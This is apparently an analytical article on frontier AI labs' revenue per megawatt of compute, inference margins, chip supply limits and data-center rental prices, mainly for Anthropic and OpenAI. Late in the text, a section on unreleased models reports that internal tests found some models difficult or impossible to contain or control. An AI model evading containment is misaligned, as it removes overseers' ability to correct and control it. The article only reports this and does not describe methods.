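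List prices have kept falling since, to $4 and $20 for the current Opus 5.5, according to Sacra. Anthropic estimated that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, Nolan reported. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have grown without them. Anthropic also sells more expensive options, including Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50.

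### Coding agents filled the capacity

Producing more tokens raises revenue only if customers buy them. Nishball and colleagues date the change in demand to December 2025, when agents "began to really work" and people started to use them for spreadsheets, charts and financial models as well as code. SemiAnalysis itself was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year, and its token spending had reached about 30% of its employees' pay. The firm is enthusiastic about AI and far from typical, but sales rose broadly enough to lift Anthropic's revenue run rate from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter.

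Agents increase spending even when the number of users stays the same. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* estimates that an agent uses five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Anthropic was well placed to charge for this extra use, since 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was usage-based and 21% came from subscriptions.

Demand then exceeded Anthropic's supply of compute, which let the company keep its prices up while its costs fell. Anthropic also rationed its compute. In April it stopped outside tools such as OpenClaw from running on flat-rate subscriptions, whose fees didn't cover the computing those tools used. Measures like this shift capacity from poorly paid uses to those billed by the token.

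Changes in the share of compute used to serve customers probably contributed little to the rise. AI After Hours reports a 40% gross margin for Anthropic in 2025, which implies that serving customers cost it about $2.75 billion. That is 40% of the $6.8 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud compute, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, Dylan Patel also said that the labs use 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. He thinks this share has been falling since the spring, because Anthropic kept adding compute while its revenue grew more slowly. That inference is shaky, since weaker demand over the summer would produce the same pattern.

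### The rise in inference margins

The inference margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that served customers, combines these effects. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's margin was −94% in 2024, when the company spent $1.94 on inference for every dollar of revenue. It estimates that the margin rose to 38% in 2025 and to the mid-60s by May 2026. Nishball and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, estimated earlier that month that it was above 70%.

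A margin can be converted into revenue per megawatt of inference compute by dividing the price of compute by one minus the margin. At $12 million per megawatt, the record looks like this:

| Period | Estimated inference margin | Implied revenue per inference megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −94% | $6 million |
| 2025 | 38% | $19 million |
| Spring 2026 | 65–70% | $34–40 million |

The 2025 margin is fairly reliable because the 40% in AI After Hours comes from confidential investor documents that the Wall Street Journal published. The 2026 margins come from SemiAnalysis's model of the company. PitchBook (2026) estimated only about 44% for the second quarter, before Anthropic published its accounts.

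Those accounts make PitchBook's gross margin of 44% hard to accept as an inference margin. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Even if all of that compute had served customers, 52% of revenue would have been left after paying for it. The margin could be 44% only if other costs were also subtracted, such as the share of revenue that cloud platforms keep.

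SemiAnalysis's 70% margin is compatible with the accounts, but if 40% of the compute bill went to inference, the second-quarter margin would have been 81%. The cloud platforms' cut may explain most of the difference. Epoch AI reports that this cut was 8% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and subtracting 8 percentage points from 81% gives 73%.

### Where the $50 million figure comes from

In the August interview, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had "gone as high as $50 million per megawatt," while compute cost $10 million to $15 million. He later gave figures of $30 million to $40 million for the labs "today" and more than $60 million for Anthropic. The differences are too large to reflect changes over time, so he probably used different denominators.

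Dividing by the whole fleet gives a much lower figure. For the end of July, the run rate is the $65 billion that Bloomberg reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but Anthropic's capacity has to be interpolated. OpenAI estimated in a memo to its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and Patel expects it to have more than 5 GW at the end of 2026. Growth at a constant rate from 1.4 GW to 5 GW would put it at about 2.9 GW in late July. With 3 GW,

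$65 billion ÷ 3 GW ≈ $22 million per megawatt of all capacity

$22 million ÷ 0.4 ≈ $54 million per megawatt of inference capacity.

The second result is close to Patel's $50 million. It depends on the inference share, and would be $43 million if that share were 50% or $65 million if it were a third.

Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues put second-quarter revenue per megawatt of "Total Compute" at $42 million. That figure makes sense if "Total Compute" covers all the compute that served customers, directly and through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for selling access to models. It can't mean Anthropic's whole fleet, because the $44 billion run rate of early May would then imply just over 1 GW, less than Anthropic is thought to have had before the year began.

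*SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) gives an even higher estimate, that a gigawatt of GB300s could earn a frontier lab over $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. The estimate comes from simulating a frontier-sized model on records of real coding work and pricing its tokens at API rates, which developers pay for direct access to a model. This describes the best use of the newest chips. If such a cluster were busy 60% of the time and half of it did research, as 22V Research assumes for Anthropic, the $100 million would fall to $30 million. Older chips and customers on subscriptions would lower it further, toward the $22 million per megawatt for the whole fleet.

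| Estimate for 2026 | Revenue per megawatt | What the revenue is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate at the end of July | $22 million | All capacity, about 3 GW |
| Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, second quarter | $42 million | Probably all inference compute |
| Dylan Patel, August | Up to $50 million | Probably inference compute |
| Run rate at the end of July | $54 million | 40% of capacity |
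| Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, August | Over $100 million | Simulated GB300s selling at API prices |

The three SemiAnalysis figures come from one firm, which sells its estimates to investors, so they don't confirm one another.

### Checking the figures against Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's stock-market filing allows a test that doesn't depend on estimates of its power capacity. According to Sacra's figures from the filing, the company had revenue of $2.545 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure, which is 58 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. In the same months of 2026, it had $1.77 of revenue per dollar of compute, three times as much. If compute costs $12 million per megawatt, those ratios correspond to revenue of $7 million and $21 million per megawatt of all capacity, close to the estimates based on power.

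The improvement came early in 2026. Using the same interpolated capacity, annualized revenue per megawatt rose from about $12 million in the first quarter to $20 million in the second, then more slowly to $22 million in the third. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from about $1.40 to $2.08 in the second quarter, then fell to $1.72 in the third because of expensive short-term compute.

The filing also suggests that $22 million may be too low. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, the third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion would pay for 2.6 to 3.9 GW, which fits the assumed 3 GW. But about $5 billion of the bill was for short-term capacity, which Dylan Patel says SpaceX has been selling at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. If Anthropic paid those prices for all of its short-term compute, it had only 1.8 to 2.7 GW, and revenue across its whole fleet was $25 million to $38 million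 per megawatt.

### Why OpenAI earns less per megawatt

OpenAI's revenue per megawatt was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025. AI After Hours gives its annualized revenue as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has disclosed year-end capacity of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW. That is $10 million per megawatt in the first two years and $10.5 million in the third. Revenue grew tenfold in two years because capacity grew almost as much. Anthropic was well behind at the end of 2025, with a $9 billion run rate and 1.4 GW, or about $6.4 million per megawatt.

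By April 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue per megawatt. AI After Hours calculated $21.4 million per megawatt for Anthropic and $12.6 million for OpenAI, but acknowledges that it divided April's revenue by capacity from the end of 2025. With capacity adjusted to April, the figures would be about $16 million and $10 million if both fleets had been growing steadily toward 5 GW. In late July, OpenAI's run rate was $40 billion on about 3.4 GW, or about $12 million per megawatt.

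Accounting explains only a little of the gap. OpenAI leaves out most of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, but it also doesn't pay for the compute that runs them, so both the revenue and the compute in the ratio are lower.

Free users may explain much of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue per inference megawatt. AI After Hours reports that only 5.5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay, and that a third of OpenAI's inference spending brings in no revenue. If OpenAI also uses 40% of its capacity for inference, it earns about $30 million per inference megawatt. Excluding the third that serves free users raises that to $45 million, closer to Anthropic's $54 million.

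## Can revenue per megawatt keep outgrowing the supply of compute?

Revenue per megawatt can probably keep rising through 2027, but not fast enough to sustain Anthropic's tenfold annual revenue growth. A frontier lab's compute roughly triples each year, so revenue per megawatt would have to grow 3.3 times each year as well. Even Dylan Patel, who is very optimistic about the labs, forecasts a much smaller increase. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute grew faster than its revenue.

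### What tenfold growth requires

Dylan Patel and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) made the optimistic case in July and August 2026. They argued that as models improve, the same chips do work that customers value more, and the labs with the best models can charge for the difference. Anthropic's record supported their case, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while its compute grew about threefold. According to figures Nolan reports, its revenue in the third quarter was still twelve times its level a year earlier.

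A lab's revenue depends on four things:

revenue = inference share × compute × compute price ÷ (1 − inference margin)

The first three terms multiply to the lab's bill for the compute that serves customers. With an inference margin of 80%, that bill is 20% of revenue, so revenue is five times the bill. For revenue to grow tenfold while compute triples, the other terms must together contribute a factor of 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3.

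Anthropic's stock-market filing gives an idea of where those terms stand. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and puts the part that served customers at less than a third. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so the inference margin was at least

1 − ($8.9 billion ÷ 3) ÷ $16.3 billion ≈ 82%.

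Subtracting the cut that cloud platforms keep would lower it by several points.

The table starts from an inference share of a third, a compute price of $12 million per megawatt and a margin of 80%. Every later row gives ten times the revenue on three times the compute.

| | Inference share | Compute price per MW | Inference margin | Revenue per inference MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | $12 million | 80% | $60 million |
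| Only the margin rises | 33% | $12 million | 94% | $200 million |
| Only the compute price rises | 33% | $40 million | 80% | $200 million |
| Price doubles, margin does the rest | 33% | $24 million | 88% | $200 million |
| Price doubles, inference share falls to a quarter | 25% | $24 million | 91% | $267 million |

Using a larger share of compute for inference can raise revenue per megawatt only by a limited amount. If Anthropic stopped all research and used every chip to serve customers, revenue would rise about threefold, and that gain could happen only once.

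At a 94% margin, customers pay $100 for something that costs the lab $6 to run. Such a margin is more plausible than it sounds because labs pay for compute by the megawatt. If new chips process three times as many tokens per megawatt at the same rent, the margin rises even if the price per token stays the same. But rivals can rent the same chips and cut their prices, so a lab keeps the gain only while its model is clearly better than theirs. Dwarkesh Patel found margins in the mid-90s by the end of 2027 hard to believe.

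He thought a rise in the price of compute was the more likely route. A higher price can raise the leading lab's revenue because it makes the alternatives to its model more expensive. If a task takes one chip-hour with the best model and five with the next best, then at $2 per chip-hour the alternative costs $10, and the leading lab can charge nearly $10 at a margin of about 80%. If the price rises to $6.70 per chip-hour, the alternative costs $33.50, and the lab can charge almost that much at the same margin, which raises its revenue per task about 3.3-fold. This works only if the task is worth $33.50 to the customer and the best model needs less computing than its rivals. The best model probably does need less for hard tasks that a weaker model fails however long it runs, but a small model is often cheaper for routine ones.

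None of this proves that growth must slow. People used the same arithmetic to doubt that Anthropic could grow tenfold in 2026, but its run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter.

### Why compute only triples

Dwarkesh Patel breaks the yearly growth of AI compute into three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3.0

Chipmakers print chips on silicon wafers. Better designs get more computing out of each wafer, and new factories produce more wafers. The largest factor in the growing supply of AI compute is that chipmakers make AI chips on advanced wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones, laptops and other devices.

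This reallocation will soon run out. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer production, one of the most advanced processes, to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Going from 86% to 100% would increase AI chip production on that process only 1.16-fold. Without reallocation, yearly production of AI compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2). Growth in the installed stock would slow more gradually, because each year's chips add to those already running. After a long period of tripling annually, the stock would grow about 2.1-fold in the first year of slower production growth and 1.9-fold in the second.

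New factories can't easily make up the difference, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines they need to print the finest circuits. In the August interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel expected about 100 of these machines in 2030.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that the profits at stake should call forth far more production. By his estimate, $6 billion invested in chip factories yields a gigawatt of new chips every year. If a gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the first year's chips will have earned for five years after five years, the second year's for four, and so on:

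(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion.

That sum would also have to pay for data centers, power and research, and $100 billion per gigawatt is a very optimistic figure. Even so, the return on the factory itself would be enormous.

Dylan Patel agreed that production will expand, but said it won't expand nearly enough before 2029. Demand for AI takes years to reach the most distant suppliers in the chain. Earlier in 2026, Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, didn't think it would need to supply mirrors for 100 machines a year, and it has only recently changed its plans. The labs can't pay for the expansion themselves because their revenue is still well below what the industry invests.

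### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

Even if growth in the world's supply of compute slows, a lab can keep tripling its own compute for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, measured by computing power rather than electricity. In Epoch's illustration, the two labs start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

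After that, they can grow only as fast as the world does. Epoch AI calculates that, even allowing for cheaper computing, continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, compute growth would slow rather than stop suddenly, because even constant spending adds chips.

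Dylan Patel's forecasts imply that the limit arrives sooner, in 2028. He estimates OpenAI and Anthropic's combined capacity at just under 4 GW at the start of 2026 and over 10 GW at the end. He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028. Under contracts already signed, the two labs get 40% to 50% of the capacity added in 2027, which would triple their total again, to 30 to 35 GW.

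To triple again in 2028, the labs would need another 60 to 70 GW, which is nearly everything the world is expected to add. Dylan Patel talks about them getting 70% to 80% of it, enough to grow about 2.6 times. He expects 90 to 100 GW of new compute in 2029, and the labs would only about double even if they got all of it.

He doubts that the labs could get so much compute at anything like today's prices. Google, Meta and Amazon have their own uses for chips, and he thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to outbid everyone else. He also expects local limits on building data centers, which would raise the price further.

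### Serving customers or doing research

If a lab earns more from its inference compute, it can use less compute to serve customers. Dylan Patel expects labs to do this, although he says most people in the industry believe the opposite. He estimates that labs now use 50% of their compute for research experiments and only 10% for developing the models they release. The final training runs are small. He says the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had far more compute than that.

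The recent record is mixed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's inference share rose from less than half in 2024 to about half in 2025. Downing puts Anthropic's share at less than a third in the first half of 2026, below Dylan Patel's figure of 40%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because Downing's is a share of compute spending and Patel's seems to be a share of capacity.

The share of compute used for inference may fall because, as revenue per megawatt rises, each megawatt serving customers can fund more research. If compute costs $12 million per megawatt and inference earns $30 million per megawatt, a lab can cover its whole compute bill with 40% of its compute on inference. At $60 million, it needs 20%. The lab can then take the difference as profit or use the freed chips for research. Dylan Patel thinks the executives and boards of both companies would choose research, because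 they expect far more from building much better AI than from paying dividends.

If a lab always cut inference to its break-even share of compute, it would earn $12 million per megawatt of total capacity however good its models became, and its revenue would grow only as fast as its compute bill. Revenue per inference megawatt could double while revenue per megawatt of total capacity stayed the same. Nobody expects a lab to go quite that far, but moving compute away from inference could offset much of the revenue gain from better models.

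Research also protects existing revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old. The company also wants its research to do more than replace old models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan built on "closing the loop", meaning that AI takes over improving AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

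Public shareholders may see it differently, as Dwarkesh Patel pointed out. Suppose a lab has 20 GW and moves 10% of it, or 2 GW, from customers to research. If each gigawatt could have earned $100 billion a year, the lab gives up $200 billion in annual revenue. At a more realistic $60 billion, it gives up $120 billion. The research may take years to increase sales, if it ever does.

Anthropic's shareholders couldn't do much about it by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders organized holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust generally elects the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the responsible development of AI alongside shareholders' financial interests.

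Shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The company could tolerate that for some time. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including an available credit line. But its compute commitments over several years are much larger than that, so it can't ignore investors indefinitely.

### Forecasts for the end of 2027

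Dylan Patel forecasts revenue of $70 million to $80 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, "blended across the company", and possibly more. He said the figure depends on who has the best model and whether the labs are allowed to keep releasing their best ones. Dwarkesh Patel thought this forecast was low. He could imagine a figure as low as $100 million only if AI progress or deployment slowed down.

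As with the 2026 estimates, the result depends heavily on which megawatts the revenue is divided by. If Anthropic has 5 GW at the end of 2026 and triples it, $75 million for each of 15,000 megawatts would be $1.1 trillion a year. If only the third that serves customers counts, it would be $375 billion. The second reading seems more likely because elsewhere in the interview Dylan Patel used $60 million to $70 million for compute that a lab assigns to inference, although "blended across the company" suggests the first. On the second reading, an inference megawatt would earn only about 25% more than the $60 million in the table's starting point, and revenue would grow a little under fourfold.

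The trillion-dollar figure comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who extended the tenfold trend by one more year. He expected Anthropic to finish 2026 with revenue of $100 billion to $150 billion a year, so another tenfold increase would bring it to at least $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He used this figure to explore what such a world would look like. He saw no deep reason why the trend had to continue, but found it plausible that the labs' revenue would keep growing astonishingly fast.

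Two rows of the table extend recent growth in the same way, starting from Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate at the end of October 2026.

| Assumption | Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Growth continues at the pace of August to October 2026 | $210 billion |
| $75 million per megawatt on a third of 15 GW | $375 billion |
| Growth continues at 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter | $480 billion |
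| The tenfold trend continues | $1 trillion or more |

A cautious reading of Dylan Patel's forecast falls between the two extrapolations from recent growth. To go from $80 billion to $1 trillion in 14 months, Anthropic would have to grow about 72% a quarter. It grew faster than that in the second quarter, so the pace isn't impossible, but the company would have to sustain it for nearly five quarters in a row from a much larger base.

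Anthropic's third-quarter results count against Dwarkesh Patel's optimistic argument that a higher price of compute raises revenue because customers end up paying for it. Revenue rose by 47%, but the compute bill rose by 76%, partly because short-term compute was so expensive. Anthropic was also cutting its own prices, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

This may be temporary, because Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, some of it in its own dedicated infrastructure. Williams calls the reason for the slower growth the biggest open question about the company's finances (*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026).

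Anthropic can pay for the compute it has ordered with less than $1 trillion in annual revenue. Williams concludes that it needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its compute commitments, and revenue reaches that level in every row of the table. The commitments have since grown slightly, to $900.9 billion in the amended filing of November 10. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the third-quarter compute bill tripled over the following year at a steady rate, Anthropic would spend about $82 billion in those twelve months, most of which the existing contracts already cover.

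They don't cover a series of them. The filing projects $451.6 billion of these costs before the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, but if revenue falls short, it has some freedom to slow its compute growth after 2027.

### Models that the labs don't sell

All these forecasts assume that labs sell their best models. In August, Dylan Patel said they had stopped selling them. OpenAI hadn't released its Astra model and had announced a two-week pause in training, and Anthropic was holding back what he believed to be the next version of Mythos. He expected revenue per megawatt to stall or fall, because other companies' models would catch up with the ones the labs were still selling. Safeguards on released models can also reduce sales. Patel complained that customers couldn't use Mythos to make inference faster, which is the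 kind of work SemiAnalysis would pay for.

When margins are high, even a small drop in margin greatly reduces revenue per megawatt. Suppose a lab triples its compute, keeps the same share for inference and pays the same price per megawatt, but stronger competition cuts its inference margin from 80% to 70%. Revenue per inference megawatt falls from $60 million to $40 million, so total revenue doubles instead of tripling. If the margin fell to 60%, revenue would grow only 1.5-fold.

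How much revenue a company loses by delaying a release depends on whether rivals delay too. Many customers would stay with Anthropic's older model if it released nothing for six months, so Azhar's figure of 80% doesn't mean that it would lose 80% of its revenue. Customers leave mostly when a competitor offers a better model, as Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter. OpenAI has since released Astra, which Mowshowitz lists among the likely reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. If both companies delayed their releases equally long, they would lose less to each other, but developers of cheaper models would still have time to catch up.

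The problem had grown by late November. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. In internal tests, these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so customers would probably pay a lot for access.

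OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements might delay releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told him that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither said how long any delay would last, and the employees' accounts are anonymous. Still, these statements and accounts make it risky to assume that every improvement inside a lab will soon raise its revenue.

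A lab could still earn something from a model it doesn't release. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for enterprise work, science and mathematics. That might preserve high prices for some uses, but it would be hard to sell enough of this restricted service to use several gigawatts of computing capacity. A lab could also use the model for its own research, which might improve the next one. Dylan Patel thinks that if progress sped up, labs would want to keep their internal models about six months ahead of their public ones anyway, for competitive as well as safety reasons. The most productive use of the newest chips would then bring in no revenue at first, but the lab would still owe rent on them.

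## Who keeps the money that a megawatt earns?

Anthropic and OpenAI still rent most of their compute for much less than it earns when used to serve customers. They keep the difference for now, and spend most of it on research. But companies that own finished data centers have begun to take a share. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic probably lost several times as much to the extra cost of short-term compute as to its latest price cuts and discounts.

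### Why the gap should narrow

In late July, Anthropic was earning roughly $54 million a year per megawatt used for inference, while a megawatt of compute usually cost $10 million to $15 million. Dwarkesh Patel called such a gap "really weird" on his podcast. If compute is scarce, a lab that can earn $54 million from a megawatt should outbid anyone offering $15 million.

How much an AI lab has to pay for a megawatt depends on who else wants it. Suppose Anthropic could earn $50 million from one more megawatt, OpenAI $30 million, and a company that runs a free model $15 million. If there is enough compute for both labs, they only have to outbid the third company, and the price stays near $15 million. If both labs want the last available megawatt, the price rises to about $30 million, and Anthropic keeps $20 million instead of $35 million.

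Dylan Patel says that anyone can now rent a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, download the Chinese model Kimi and earn more than the rent. He says this has started to push rents up.

However, labs can pay $40 million per megawatt for some of their compute only if most of it costs far less. Anthropic uses more than half of its capacity for research and training, so its revenue across all capacity was only about $22 million per megawatt in July. If it had to pay $25 million for every megawatt, it would lose money before paying any salaries. Its yearly compute bill for 5 GW would rise from $60 billion, at $12 million per megawatt, to $125 billion.

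### The SpaceX deals

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was badly short of compute. It made subscribers' allowances run out faster during the busiest hours, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, had compute to spare. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), xAI had mixed several types of chip in its Colossus 1 data center, which made training there difficult, and had moved training to a newer site.

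In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, as inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports. Google followed in June with a deal for about 110,000 Nvidia chips at $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. That works out at

$920 million ÷ (110,000 chips × 730 hours) ≈ $11.46 per chip-hour,

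about twice the going rate for such chips on the spot market, according to Dwarkesh Patel. If each chip draws 1,944 watts, as Epoch AI estimates for a GB300, Google pays about $52 million a year per megawatt of server power.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates from the contracts SpaceX filed that Anthropic pays about $5.27 per chip-hour. The gap between the two customers is smaller per megawatt, because Colossus 1 contains mostly older chips that draw less power. If all of Anthropic's chips were H100s, it would pay about $36 million per megawatt. HSBC estimates the two deals at $22 million to $50 million per megawatt.

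Ontiveros and colleagues call this value-based pricing: SpaceX charges according to what a lab can earn from the compute instead of adding a margin to its own costs. They write that rents of $30 million to $50 million pay back the purchase price in less than a year. Using their own cost figure of $50 million per megawatt, payback would take 12 to 20 months, which is still very fast.

SpaceX now earns more than half of its revenue by renting AI compute to rivals (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). That income could disappear quickly. Google can give notice from 2027, though Musk says Google wants more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

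### Why most compute is still cheap

Cape Fear Advisors collected prices for contracts of different lengths from company documents. The table shows them in millions of dollars per megawatt per year. Most are per megawatt of computing equipment rather than of the whole site.

| How long the customer is bound | Contract | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts, third quarter of 2026 | About 40 |
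| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google | 22–50 |
| Three years | Recent contracts at IREN, a neocloud | Over 20 |
| Five years | Nvidia renting from IREN | 18.2–18.7 |
| Five years or more | Average at Nscale, another neocloud | 13.5 |
| Five years | Microsoft renting from IREN | 9.7 |

CoreWeave and IREN published the short-term and three-year prices. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the prices for contracts of five years or more by dividing each contract's value by its capacity. The SpaceX range is HSBC's estimate.

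Contract length can't explain all of the differences. Nvidia and Microsoft both signed five-year contracts with IREN, yet Nvidia pays almost twice as much per megawatt. The companies signed these contracts at different times and for different chips. CoreWeave also doesn't make clear whether its $40 million is per megawatt of computing equipment or per megawatt of site power. If it is per megawatt of computing equipment, IREN's ratio between the two would make it about $25 million per megawatt of site power.

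Most capacity sells at the lower prices because builders need a customer before they can borrow. Dylan Patel says a cloud company usually plans a site, finds a customer who signs a long contract, and then uses that contract to borrow the money. According to CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a typical five-year contract repays all the debt on the equipment before it ends, and whatever the chips earn afterwards is extra.

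Long contracts also make borrowing cheaper, but the saving is much smaller than the extra revenue from shorter contracts. IREN pays about 7.1% on $3.6 billion of debt for its 200-megawatt Microsoft project and 9.0% on debt for customers with weaker credit. On $18 million of debt per megawatt, the lower rate saves about $0.3 million a year. IREN's three-year customers pay over $10 million more per megawatt each year than Microsoft does.

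An owner that can build with its own money has a much better option, which is to rent at short-term prices instead of signing a long contract. Microsoft will pay IREN about $48 million per megawatt over five years. Six months at CoreWeave's short-term price would bring in $20 million per megawatt, so the owner would earn more than IREN if rents averaged more than about $6.3 million a year for the remaining four and a half years. SpaceX and Meta can take that risk because they can build before they have found a customer. Most builders still can't, so Dylan Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027.

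Lenders are becoming more willing to share the risk. In August, CoreWeave closed a loan of $2.6 billion that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). Customers are also providing some of the money. In the third quarter, they paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). If more builders can borrow without a five-year customer contract, fewer will accept $10 million per megawatt.

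CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July and has since raised them another 10%, a combined increase of about 37.5%, according to Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Can Raise Prices Twice in Three Months*. Customers with older contracts keep their old prices until those contracts expire. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) quotes CoreWeave's chief executive as saying that more than 130,000 of its chips come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 in 2028.

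CoreWeave's shareholders have so far kept none of the money. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the second quarter the company had revenue of $2,575 million, lost $49 million on operations and paid $640 million in interest. Lenders received about 25 cents of every dollar of revenue. In the same quarter, Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of 39.3 cents per dollar of revenue and Google's made 35.5 cents, although both also sell many services besides AI computing.

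### What short-term compute cost Anthropic

Anthropic's third quarter shows how quickly higher rents can use up the gains from growth. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the quarter, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million.

In its amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of spending on short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges from a program that matches employees' donations. Anthropic doesn't name the compute supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.028 billion of third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

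Anthropic also doesn't say how much more this compute cost than compute on long contracts, so its result at long-term prices depends on an assumption. If short-term compute cost *k* times as much as the same compute on a long contract, the saving would have been

$5.0 billion × (1 − 1/*k*).

The table adds that saving to the reported result. The adjusted margin, which was actually 15%, leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges.

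| Short-term price relative to long-term price | Saving | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times | $0.6 billion | About zero | 18% |
| 1.5 times | $1.7 billion | $1.1 billion | 25% |
| 2 times | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion | 30% |
| 3 times | $3.3 billion | $2.8 billion | 35% |

A premium of only 13% over the long-term price would account for Anthropic's whole loss. The actual price was probably two to three times the long-term price, since SpaceX was selling at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt and long contracts cost around $12 million. On that assumption, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.9 billion to $2.8 billion without the premium, even after the donation charges.

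Anthropic may still have been right to buy the compute, because it couldn't have bought the same capacity at long-term prices that quarter and would otherwise have had less. At $40 million per megawatt, compute still pays for itself if it serves customers and earns anything close to $54 million. Compute used for research can't pay for itself in the same quarter.

The premium may grow before it shrinks. At full delivery, Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly twice Anthropic's short-term bill in the third quarter. Anthropic can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, but some of the long-term capacity it plans to use instead may arrive late. About $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on conditions, such as suppliers finding financing, or include termination rights that Anthropic could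 use. Nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027. SpaceX can also give notice, which would leave Anthropic short of compute if the new sites weren't ready.

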